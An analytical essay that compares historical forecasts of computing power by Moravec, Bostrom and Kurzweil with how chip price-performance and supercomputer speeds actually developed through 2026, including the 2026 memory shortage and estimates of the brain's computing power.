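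The later warnings were partly right. AI Impacts' figures for about 2011 to 2017 imply a tenfold gain in price-performance every ten to sixteen years. The same gain would take about eleven years at the pace of 1975–1985, the slowest decade in Nordhaus's table, and every other decade was much faster. The warnings were wrong for graphics chips, since the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips rose tenfold about every five years between 2007 and 2025. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* argues that the 2011 paper declared parallel computing dead too early because it confused a limit of the silicon with Amdahl's law, which depends on the program.

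Forecasters can't dismiss the next warning that Moore's law will end just because earlier ones were wrong. The gains from packing components more cleverly ran out in the 1970s, and the gains from lowering voltages ran out in the 2000s. Growth continued each time because engineers had another source of improvement, and the trend doesn't guarantee that they will have one next time.

### The research behind the trend

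Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They added up the research spending of Intel, Samsung and more than two dozen other firms, and divided it by the average pay of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired rather than a headcount, so it also includes spending on laboratories and equipment.

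Research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, doubling about every ten years, while chip density grew 35% a year in logarithmic terms. Bloom and colleagues assume that density grew at a steady rate, and in an aside they say of talk about a slowdown that "there always seems to be such discussion!" If density growth did slow, each researcher achieved even less than they estimate. The size of the increase in research effort depends on which firms' spending is counted, but their most conservative measure still shows an eightfold increase.

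Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply, objects to the word "harder". Chips had doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s, which made them some 32 million times as dense. One more doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first had, so it is not surprising that it took more people. This is a fair point about how to describe the finding, but it doesn't help a forecaster who extrapolates the doublings, because each one still costs more than the last. Semiconductor companies often treated the doubling as a target and spent what it took to meet it. They could do so because the chip market kept growing, but research spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

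### Rates in 2025 and 2026

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted trends to 102 Nvidia data-center chips released between 2007 and 2025. The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI and covers chips from several companies sold between 2023 and 2025.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Speed on 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Speed on 64-bit numbers | 20% to 40% | 2.1 to 3.8 years |
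| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 years |
| AI chips of all makers, performance per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years |

Much of the spread comes from price. Nvidia's 16-bit speed rose by 62% a year, but launch prices rose by 15% a year, so speed per dollar rose by only 41% a year. The rest comes mostly from specialisation, since Nvidia has used new transistors for calculations with the short numbers that AI programs use. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, depends on separate memory chips that have improved much more slowly.

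"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, gives an even higher rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares older chips working on 16-bit numbers with newer ones working on 4-bit numbers, which makes its rate nearly double their own estimate. Chip designers can't keep making gains by shortening the numbers for long, because few bits are left to remove.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one. Its estimate of 49% a year is still higher than the 41% of Del Sozzo and colleagues, partly because it corrects for inflation. Without that correction it would be 45%. Epoch AI also gives more weight to the chips on which buyers spent more, and the three years it covers include an unusually good generation of chips. Because the record is so short,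 the uncertainty is wide, from 36% to 66% a year. But a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, an improvement of roughly 49% a year.

The amount of computing power a dollar buys also depends on the buyer. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Google designs its chip for itself and pays only what its manufacturing partners charge, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

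None of these rates describes the total computing used for AI. The amount used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Both sets of figures end in 2025, before the sharpest rise in the price of memory. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains that AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, which competes with ordinary memory for the same silicon wafers. Manufacturers have shifted production toward it because it earns them more. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although shipments rose by only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times what it was.

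The effect on a buyer depends on how much of the machine is memory. TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* reports that prices have risen by 20% to 30% or more for servers with graphics chips and have at least tripled for servers with only ordinary processors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reports that Nvidia has told its largest customers to expect a further rise of more than 15% from early 2027.

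If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, a price increase of 20% to 30% cancels five to eight months of progress. Tripling the price of an ordinary server would cancel five to eight years of progress at the slower pace that AI Impacts found for 2011 to 2017.

Memory manufacturers expect the shortage to last through 2028, and the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is one of the three largest memory manufacturers, has said it could last until 2030. When it ends, prices may fall back toward the old trend, but that trend was already slow for memory. Twenty years at the rates in the table would multiply 16-bit speed per dollar by more than 900 and memory bandwidth per dollar by about 4.5.

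## Moravec and Bostrom in 1998 on when hardware would match the brain

In separate papers in 1998, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Nick Bostrom extended the trend in computing power to estimate when hardware would match the human brain. Moravec made the estimate for a computer costing $1,000, and Bostrom for the largest supercomputers. Moravec put the brain at 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Bostrom put it at up to 10¹⁷. Bostrom later cited the range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ in his simulation paper.

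### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from it because scientists understood it better than most of the brain, and because robot vision programs do a similar job. He reasoned as follows:

- The retina sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
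- It does this about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of it computes as much per cubic centimetre, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second.

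A decade later, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec redid the last step by comparing weights. He counted only the 0.02 gram of the retina that processes images. The 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier than that, and he rounded his answer to the same 10¹⁴.

That step is also the easiest to dispute. The journal printed objections from Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, and from several other readers, along with Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg, who wrote *Jupiter Brains*, pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more in the same space. He also preferred to compare numbers of neurons, noting that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. But his smaller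 ratio would lower the estimate, since multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10¹² to 10¹³ operations per second.

Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one of twice the size, so it should maximize computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He accepted that the retina might not be typical of the brain, because it has to be thin enough to let light through. That constraint may have made it unusually efficient, or it may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

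Another reader, Paul Hughes, thought that structures inside each neuron might do a lot of computing that Moravec had ignored. Moravec replied, convincingly, that he had measured what the retina does as a whole, so his figure already included the work of anything inside its cells.

Moravec's estimate allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He was assuming very efficient programs that would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do, without simulating each neuron.

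Moravec checked his retina calculation against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a computer with 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one tenth or one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check lends the retina calculation very little support.

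### The date for a $1,000 brain

Moravec thought the largest supercomputers would have enough power to match the brain within a decade, but that nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person can do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

To estimate when hardware would match the brain, Moravec plotted the computing power per dollar of about 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The doubling time had fallen from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) puts personal computers at just over 100 MIPS, about a millionfold short, or 20 doublings. These would take until about 2017 at 12 months each, 2027 at 18 months or 2037 at two years. Moravec forecast the 2020s, and said that home computers would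 reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He described this as the result of "the present rate", but the date allowed for some slowing.

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how they changed. The table adds the dates he gave in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and in *Scientific American*.

| Year | Operations per second for a brain | Forecast |
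|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | About ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010, a $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s |
| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | A home computer in 20 to 30 years |

Moravec based his 1974 figure on a comparison of switching operations in brains and circuits. In *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, which made his estimate of the computing power needed ten times higher. His date for a cheap machine hardly moved, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected. The date held steady because these two revisions happened to cancel, so its steadiness is not much of a reason to trust it.

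People also confuse Moravec's dates for hardware with dates for AI. *Hans Moravec*, an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the blog as saying that he predicted human-level AI by 2010. In *Mind Children*, 2010 was his date for a supercomputer with enough power for it. That hardware arrived early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second.

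### Bostrom's count of synapses

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted signals between neurons. He took 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses (connections) each, and assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals a second, with about 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷.

Bostrom treated this as close to an upper limit, because it assumes that every signal matters. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a message to stand out from the noise, so many of the signals may be redundant. For the lower limit he used Moravec's 10¹⁴. He also considered that the brain might depend on timing as fine as a thousandth of a second, which would raise the upper figure tenfold but delay the date by only three to five years.

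The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom calculated that its successors would reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ in about 2015 if speed doubled every 12 months or in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months. The arithmetic gives about 2014 and 2022 for 10¹⁷, so he allowed a little extra time.

Both forecasts came true on time. The BlueGene/L supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California reached 1.37 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) ranking. By TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) ranking, it had doubled its speed again and was still the only system above 10¹⁴. TOP500 (2018) put Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, at 1.22 × 10¹⁷ in June 2018, and ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018) called it the first system past 10¹⁷. China's TaihuLight had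 come within 7% of 10¹⁷ two years earlier.

From December 1997 to Summit in 2018, the record doubled about every 15 months, midway between the two doubling times Bostrom assumed. Growth then slowed to a doubling about every two years, and LineShine's score in 2026 was 18 times Summit's. The ranking leaves out most of the large AI data centers, so it understates how fast the biggest machines have grown since 2018.

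In 2000 Bostrom added a note that progress seemed to be ahead of schedule, because IBM planned to build a Blue Gene computer capable of more than 10¹⁵ operations per second by around 2005. In November 2005, BlueGene/L had little more than a quarter of that speed. Extending the trend from 1997 would have given between 6 × 10¹³ and 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which was a more accurate forecast than IBM's plan.

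### Whether $1,000 buys a brain in 2026

It is harder to say whether Moravec was right. In 2008 he put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS, a hundred times the figure for 1997. That meant a doubling every 20 months, slower than the fastest rate he had given. He thought closing the remaining 10,000-fold gap with the brain would take "only about 20 or 30 years", or until 2028 to 2038.

Whether hardware has since matched the brain depends on what one counts. A 16-core desktop processor that runs at 5.5 billion cycles a second and completes four instructions per core in each cycle performs about 350,000 MIPS, nearly 300 times too few. The table compares it with Nvidia's RTX 5090 and with the RTX 5070, which $1,000 could still buy in August 2026. The 5070's 32-bit speed is an estimate based on the 5090's ratio of 32-bit to 4-bit ratings.

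| What one counts | Hardware | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 16-core processor | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 1/280 |
| 32-bit arithmetic | RTX 5070 | 3 × 10¹³ | Just under a third |
| 32-bit arithmetic | RTX 5090 | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | About equal |
| 4-bit arithmetic, skipping some zeros | RTX 5070 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 10 times |
| 4-bit arithmetic, skipping some zeros | RTX 5090 | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 34 times |

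So either hardware has already comfortably exceeded Moravec's forecast, or the forecast will come true in about sixteen years if general-purpose processors double in speed every two years.

Each count can be defended. Moravec took his MIPS figures from benchmarks that test calculation, memory and other parts of a computer together. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS only for playing chess, and at 1,000 MIPS for general-purpose work. By that standard, arithmetic that only some programs can use should not count toward a graphics card's speed. But he based his estimate of the brain's computing power on detecting edges in images, which is the kind of repetitive arithmetic that graphics cards do best. For that task, 32-bit arithmetic seems a fairer measure than general instructions, and 4-bit arithmetic may be too coarse.

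Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, converted between MIPS and FLOP/s with a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers. By that formula, 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the RTX 5070 just about matches a brain.

If Moravec's $1,000 means 1997 dollars, it is worth about $2,000 now. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in January 2025, so by the 32-bit count his forecast came true in the middle of the decade he named, ignoring the cost of the rest of the computer. By late 2026 the card cost at least $5,000, and $2,000 no longer bought a single card with enough 32-bit arithmetic to match his estimate for the brain.

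Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect and one of the 1998 commentators, anticipated this. He objected that the cheap machine need not be a general-purpose computer, and proposed adding reprogrammable chips to an ordinary desktop. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped, and mentioned graphics hardware, but he thought the advantage might not last. He gave the example of the modem, whose work ordinary processors had recently taken over. The opposite happened with graphics chips, as AI programs moved onto them.

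Bostrom's forecast doesn't have this problem, because the ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic and counting less demanding operations could only have brought his milestones forward. The choice of precision still greatly affects how far supercomputers have surpassed the brain. Lux, a new American machine, performs 3.17 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 64 bits and 4 × 10¹⁹ at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers, up 14%* (2026). These speeds are about three times and 400 times Bostrom's highest estimate for the brain.

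### Later estimates of the brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One counts what neurons and synapses do, as Bostrom had, and another scales up from a part of the brain, as Moravec had. A third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information.

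Carlsmith found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. He gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, because it differs from the rest of the brain and it is unclear how much computing would fully reproduce what it does. Some recent models of retinal neurons suggested higher numbers, but he considered them weak evidence. Moravec's figure and Ray Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ are both within Carlsmith's range, although Moravec's method is now less well regarded.

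The range covers four orders of magnitude, while Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates were three apart. Carlsmith stresses that neuroscientists still have no consensus, two decades later, on how much computing power would match the brain.

Copying a brain in detail would take far more computing power than matching its abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that it would need 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP/s, depending on whether the copy includes only the firing of neurons, their electrical behaviour or their chemistry as well. Grace calculated that, at 2015 prices, renting enough computing power to meet Moravec's estimate for the brain would have cost about $3 an hour, while renting enough for the most detailed copy would have cost a trillion dollars an hour.

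### What the hardware did and did not bring

BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005, but no humanlike AI followed. Bostrom noted the milestone that October and said there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough. In 2008 he explained that he had only meant to set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he gave it less than a 50% chance. Grace likewise reasoned from the price of $3 an hour that if Moravec's number was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun by 2015.

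Part of the explanation is that creating an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and takes about 10¹⁰ to label one picture. Moravec had partly foreseen this. He imagined factories where supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would learn from large sets of examples and then copy the results into every robot.

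That picture fits the later history quite well. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A computer matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would need about a century for that, and one 1,000 times as fast would need about five weeks. Summit, the first supercomputer that fast, topped the world supercomputer ranking in 2018. The timing is consistent with Moravec's view that computing power sets the pace of AI, but it is far from proof, because GPT-3 also needed a new neural network design and a vast amount of text from the internet.

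Hanson had raised a related doubt in 1998. Moravec's evidence that AI improves in step with hardware came from chess, vision and speech. Many researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power was the bottleneck, and worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Progress in those fields is therefore weak evidence about progress on the other problems. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. Language models largely support his view, since they acquire their knowledge by using computing power to process text.

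Bostrom's forecasts about software were less accurate. He guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules well enough to copy them by about 2012. He also thought that backpropagation, a standard way of training artificial neural networks, worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Developers later used backpropagation to train networks with billions of connections, without first working out how the brain learns.

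Moravec misjudged who would pay. David Villa, another commentator, suggested that spending $20 million or more on a humanlike AI would be worthwhile, if only to prove it was possible. Moravec replied that nobody with money saw enough need for it. By the end of 2025, five large American cloud companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing, according to the Top500's organisers, quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Moravec had compared the price of one machine with the wages of one person. But a single data center can serve millions of users, so a very expensive machine can pay for itself long before a brain's worth of computing costs $1,000.

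### Bostrom's fifteen-year limit

Bostrom did not think Moore's law could continue indefinitely. Even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light would control a volume that grows only with the cube of time, and the Bekenstein bound limits the information in that volume. Exponential growth must therefore end, unless someone discovers new physics.

He thought the trend would stop being good evidence much sooner than that. Moore's law, he wrote, "probably hasn't got much predictive power" beyond about fifteen years, which for him meant 2012. He did not predict that growth would stop then. For later dates, a forecaster has to look at what is physically feasible and accept much more uncertainty about timing. Even if a machine is feasible and people want it, he wrote, a feasibility study "will still not tell us when" they will build it.

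By this rule, Bostrom's forecast for 10¹⁴ was safely inside the limit, but his dates for 10¹⁷ were three to twelve years beyond it. To support the view that growth could continue, he listed technologies then in development, including extreme ultraviolet light for drawing finer circuits, chips with more layers, and machines that link many moderately fast processors. But the dates came from the doubling time, and the forecast succeeded partly because he allowed nine years between the earliest and latest.

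Moravec set no such limit. He forecast about thirty years ahead, and argued that the industry would overcome the next obstacles because it had overcome earlier ones. He expected "quantum interference" components, which switch using the wave behaviour of electrons, to start taking over within about ten years and perhaps to speed up progress. These components did not take over, and the gains that brought graphics cards to 10¹⁴ came mostly from ordinary transistors working in parallel.

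## Kurzweil's accelerating returns

When Moravec dated the $1,000 brain, he allowed for some slowing in the trend. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on machines that read print and recognise speech, expected the trend to speed up. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that the computing power a dollar buys grows exponentially, and that the rate of growth is itself growing exponentially. He drew four dates from this:

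| Around | What one can buy | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One human brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2037 | One human brain for one cent | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2049 | All human brains for $1,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2059 | All human brains for one cent | 2 × 10²⁶ |

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. His estimate falls between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Bostrom's 10¹⁷. For "all human brains" he assumed ten billion people.

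Kurzweil thought that errors in these estimates hardly mattered, because such fast growth would soon make up for them. In 2005 he halved his figure for the brain to 10¹⁶ calculations per second and kept the same dates. He also estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10¹⁹, a thousand times more. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2031, less than nine years after it would buy 10¹⁶.

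### Forty-nine machines and five technologies

Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: the electromechanical devices of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which are the only one of the five that Moore's law describes.

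Kurzweil's points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. By his reading, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Critics of such forecasts often point out that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil agreed that this happens to any single technology, whose progress follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then flat. But he argued that when progress in one technology flattens, engineers move to another, so the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. He thought limits on matter and energy would not constrain this growth until after the twenty-first century.

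Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes. He wrote that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. Nanotubes did not take over. After Dennard scaling ended, designers turned to parallel and specialised chips, which are still made of silicon and mostly flat, apart from stacked memory. Kurzweil's defenders could count these chips as the sixth technology, but if anything that keeps growth going counts as a new technology, the claim that a new one always arrives is almost impossible to disprove.

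Four changes of technology are also a small sample. They are some evidence that another would come, but much weaker evidence that it would come on time and bring faster growth than the last.

### How the model works

Kurzweil offered a mathematical model to explain why growth should accelerate. It has three quantities: V, the computing speed that a dollar buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and N, the amount people spend on computing. He made three assumptions:

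- Speed per dollar is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW.
- Computers help people design better computers. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to the computing done, which is spending times speed per dollar: dW/dt = bNV.
- Spending grows exponentially, so N = N₀e^(gt).

If spending stays at N₀, then dW/dt = kW, where k = abN₀. Because W grows at a rate proportional to its own size, W and V both grow exponentially, in proportion to e^(kt), with a fixed doubling time as in an ordinary Moore's law.

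With rising spending, the equation becomes dW/dt = ke^(gt)W. The growth rate is now ke^(gt), which rises exponentially. Adding up the growth from the start to time t gives:

W = W₀ × exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

V follows the same curve, because it is proportional to W. Mathematicians call this a double exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially. For example, if k is 35% a year and g is 7%, speed per dollar doubles every two years at first, every year after a decade, and every six months after two decades.

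The algebra that Kurzweil printed in 2001 gives a different result, V = A × (B^(Ct))^(Dt), where A, B, C and D are constants. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this equals A × B^(CDt²), whose exponent grows only as the square of time. Here the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by the same percentage. Kurzweil corrected the derivation in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

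The corrected mathematics still depends heavily on how knowledge affects computer speed. Moravec (1999) tried several possibilities in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. If each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, and computers produce all the new knowledge, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, it again becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought the first assumption too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete.

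Kurzweil also considered equations that lead to infinity. He rejected them because matter and energy seem to be finite, and because he thought past trends matched a double exponential. The second reason weakens the model as an explanation, because if he chose the equation for its fit to the data, that fit is not independent evidence that the equation is right.

### The fitted formula

For his dates, Kurzweil used a formula fitted to the twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then:

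S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the power of 3.4 equals 1, so S is 10^(6 − 11), or 10⁻⁵, about one calculation a day. In 2000 it equals 3.4, so S is 10^(20.4 − 11), or 10^9.4. The table covers some other years, with the doubling time the formula implies for each.

| Year | 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 6.0 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
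| 2000 | 20.4 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2026 | 28.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 37.2 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The formula does not fit Kurzweil's own model. It multiplies the growth rate by 3.4 each century, an increase of about 1.2% a year. In the model, the growth rate rises in step with spending on computing, so spending would also have grown by 1.2% a year. The 2005 appendix puts that spending at about $1 trillion a year, which implies nearly $300 billion in 1905, decades before anyone could buy an electronic computer. Spending must have grown much faster than that, and if the model were right, computing power per dollar would have accelerated much faster too.

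Research on chips had the same pattern. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 18-fold, and they assumed that chip density grew at a steady rate. In a model like Kurzweil's, that rise in effort should have made density grow about 18 times as fast.

### What $1,000 really buys

By the formula, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 and 10¹⁷ in 2026. How real chips compare depends on which calculations are counted. Kurzweil assumed that from 2000 onward most calculations would be the kind that neural networks use, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. Counting the low-precision calculations of AI chips is therefore a fair test of his forecast, and counting the 32-bit calculations of older software is a stricter one.

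Epoch AI counts bit-operations, which convert to 8-bit operations when divided by eight. The average dollar spent on AI chips bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in late 2025, in 2025 dollars. The table below compares these and a few other figures with the formula's values for 2023 and 2026. The prices cover only the chip or card.

| Hardware | What one counts | Operations per second for $1,000 | Compared with the formula |
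|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold in early 2023, average | 8-bit, 2025 dollars | 7 × 10¹³ | 1/150 of the 2023 value |
| Google chip of 2023 | Kurzweil's own figure, 2023 dollars | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1/80 of the 2023 value |
| AI chips sold in late 2025, average | 8-bit, 2025 dollars | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1/630 of the 2026 value |
| Google's TPU v6e, at Google's own cost | 8-bit, 2025 dollars | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1/240 of the 2026 value |
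| RTX 5070, August 2026 | 32-bit, 2026 dollars | 3 × 10¹³ | 1/3,700 of the 2026 value |
| RTX 5070, August 2026 | 4-bit, skipping some zeros, 2026 dollars | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1/110 of the 2026 value |

Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by 2023, but in late 2026 it still does not. Even by the most generous count in the table, $1,000 buys only a twentieth of his 2001 figure for a brain. Inflation explains little of the gap. If he meant dollars of the year 2000, his $1,000 is worth roughly $1,900 now, which would nearly double each figure in the table.

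Actual progress was also falling further behind the forecast. Between early 2023 and late 2025, computing power per dollar grew 2.5-fold by Epoch AI's measure, while the formula implies about an eightfold increase.

Soon after the essay appeared, in an early-2000s reply to a critic, Kurzweil mentioned that he had recently bought a 1,000 MIPS computer for $2,000. That is 500 MIPS for $1,000, a fifth of the formula's value for 2000. Kurzweil could answer that from 2000 onward he was counting cheaper neural-network calculations. But then the formula would combine two different measures in one curve, and some of the growth would come from changing what is counted.

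### A curve without a mechanism

A critic who had followed the chip industry's technical roadmaps at the time objected in 2022 that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored what was producing it. Around 2000, chip companies were trying to beat the targets in a shared roadmap, so progress was faster than Moore's law for a few years. Engineers generally expected this to be temporary. They also knew that Dennard scaling was about to end, which lecturers were already discussing with undergraduates. A forecaster who had asked the engineers would have considered even ordinary exponential growth a good outcome, and accelerating growth less likely still.

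The critic also accused Kurzweil of distorting his data. On a chart of transistor sizes, a single point from before the silicon era pulled the fitted curve down at the left, which made it turn up at the right. That complaint is weaker for the chart of computing power per dollar, which includes many machines from before the silicon chip. The complaint about mechanism applies to both charts. Moore had taken a different approach in 1975, when he forecast a slowdown by examining the causes of past growth.

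A mechanism isn't always necessary for a good forecast. Moravec and Bostrom also extended trends, and Bostrom's dates for supercomputers were fairly accurate. But Bostrom used a range of doubling times and distrusted the trend beyond about fifteen years. Kurzweil extended a rate that was itself increasing, for half a century, so a small error in how fast it was increasing would lead to an enormous error in the forecast. The formula implies that $1,000 will buy 1.3 × 10¹⁰ times as much computing in 2049 as in 2023. If the doubling time stayed at its 2023 value of 11 months, the gain would be about 4 × 10⁸, roughly a thirtieth as much.

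### Exponential, or faster?

Some evidence supports Kurzweil's claim that growth has accelerated. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested six long data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject steady exponential growth in all six, but wrote that this raises questions about whether past trends can last.

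Evidence against steady growth does not establish a double exponential. In Nordhaus's record, rapid progress began abruptly around 1944. A series with one such bend would fail a test for steady growth even if growth had been steady both before and after it.

After the 1940s, growth both slowed and sped up. Nordhaus found that the slowest decade of growth was 1975–1985. According to AI Impacts, Sandberg and Bostrom used a different set of prices and also found that growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then recovered. If growth had followed a double exponential, it would only have sped up. Kurzweil was writing in 2001, after fifteen years of unusually fast growth, when a curve that bends upward would have fitted best.

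The world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold between 1993 and 2000, and 130-fold between 2000 and 2007, according to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), which takes the figures from a 2011 study by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López. Growth accelerated, with the doubling time falling from 16 months to 12. But total capacity depends on spending as well as price-performance, so its growth could accelerate even if price-performance improved at a steady rate.

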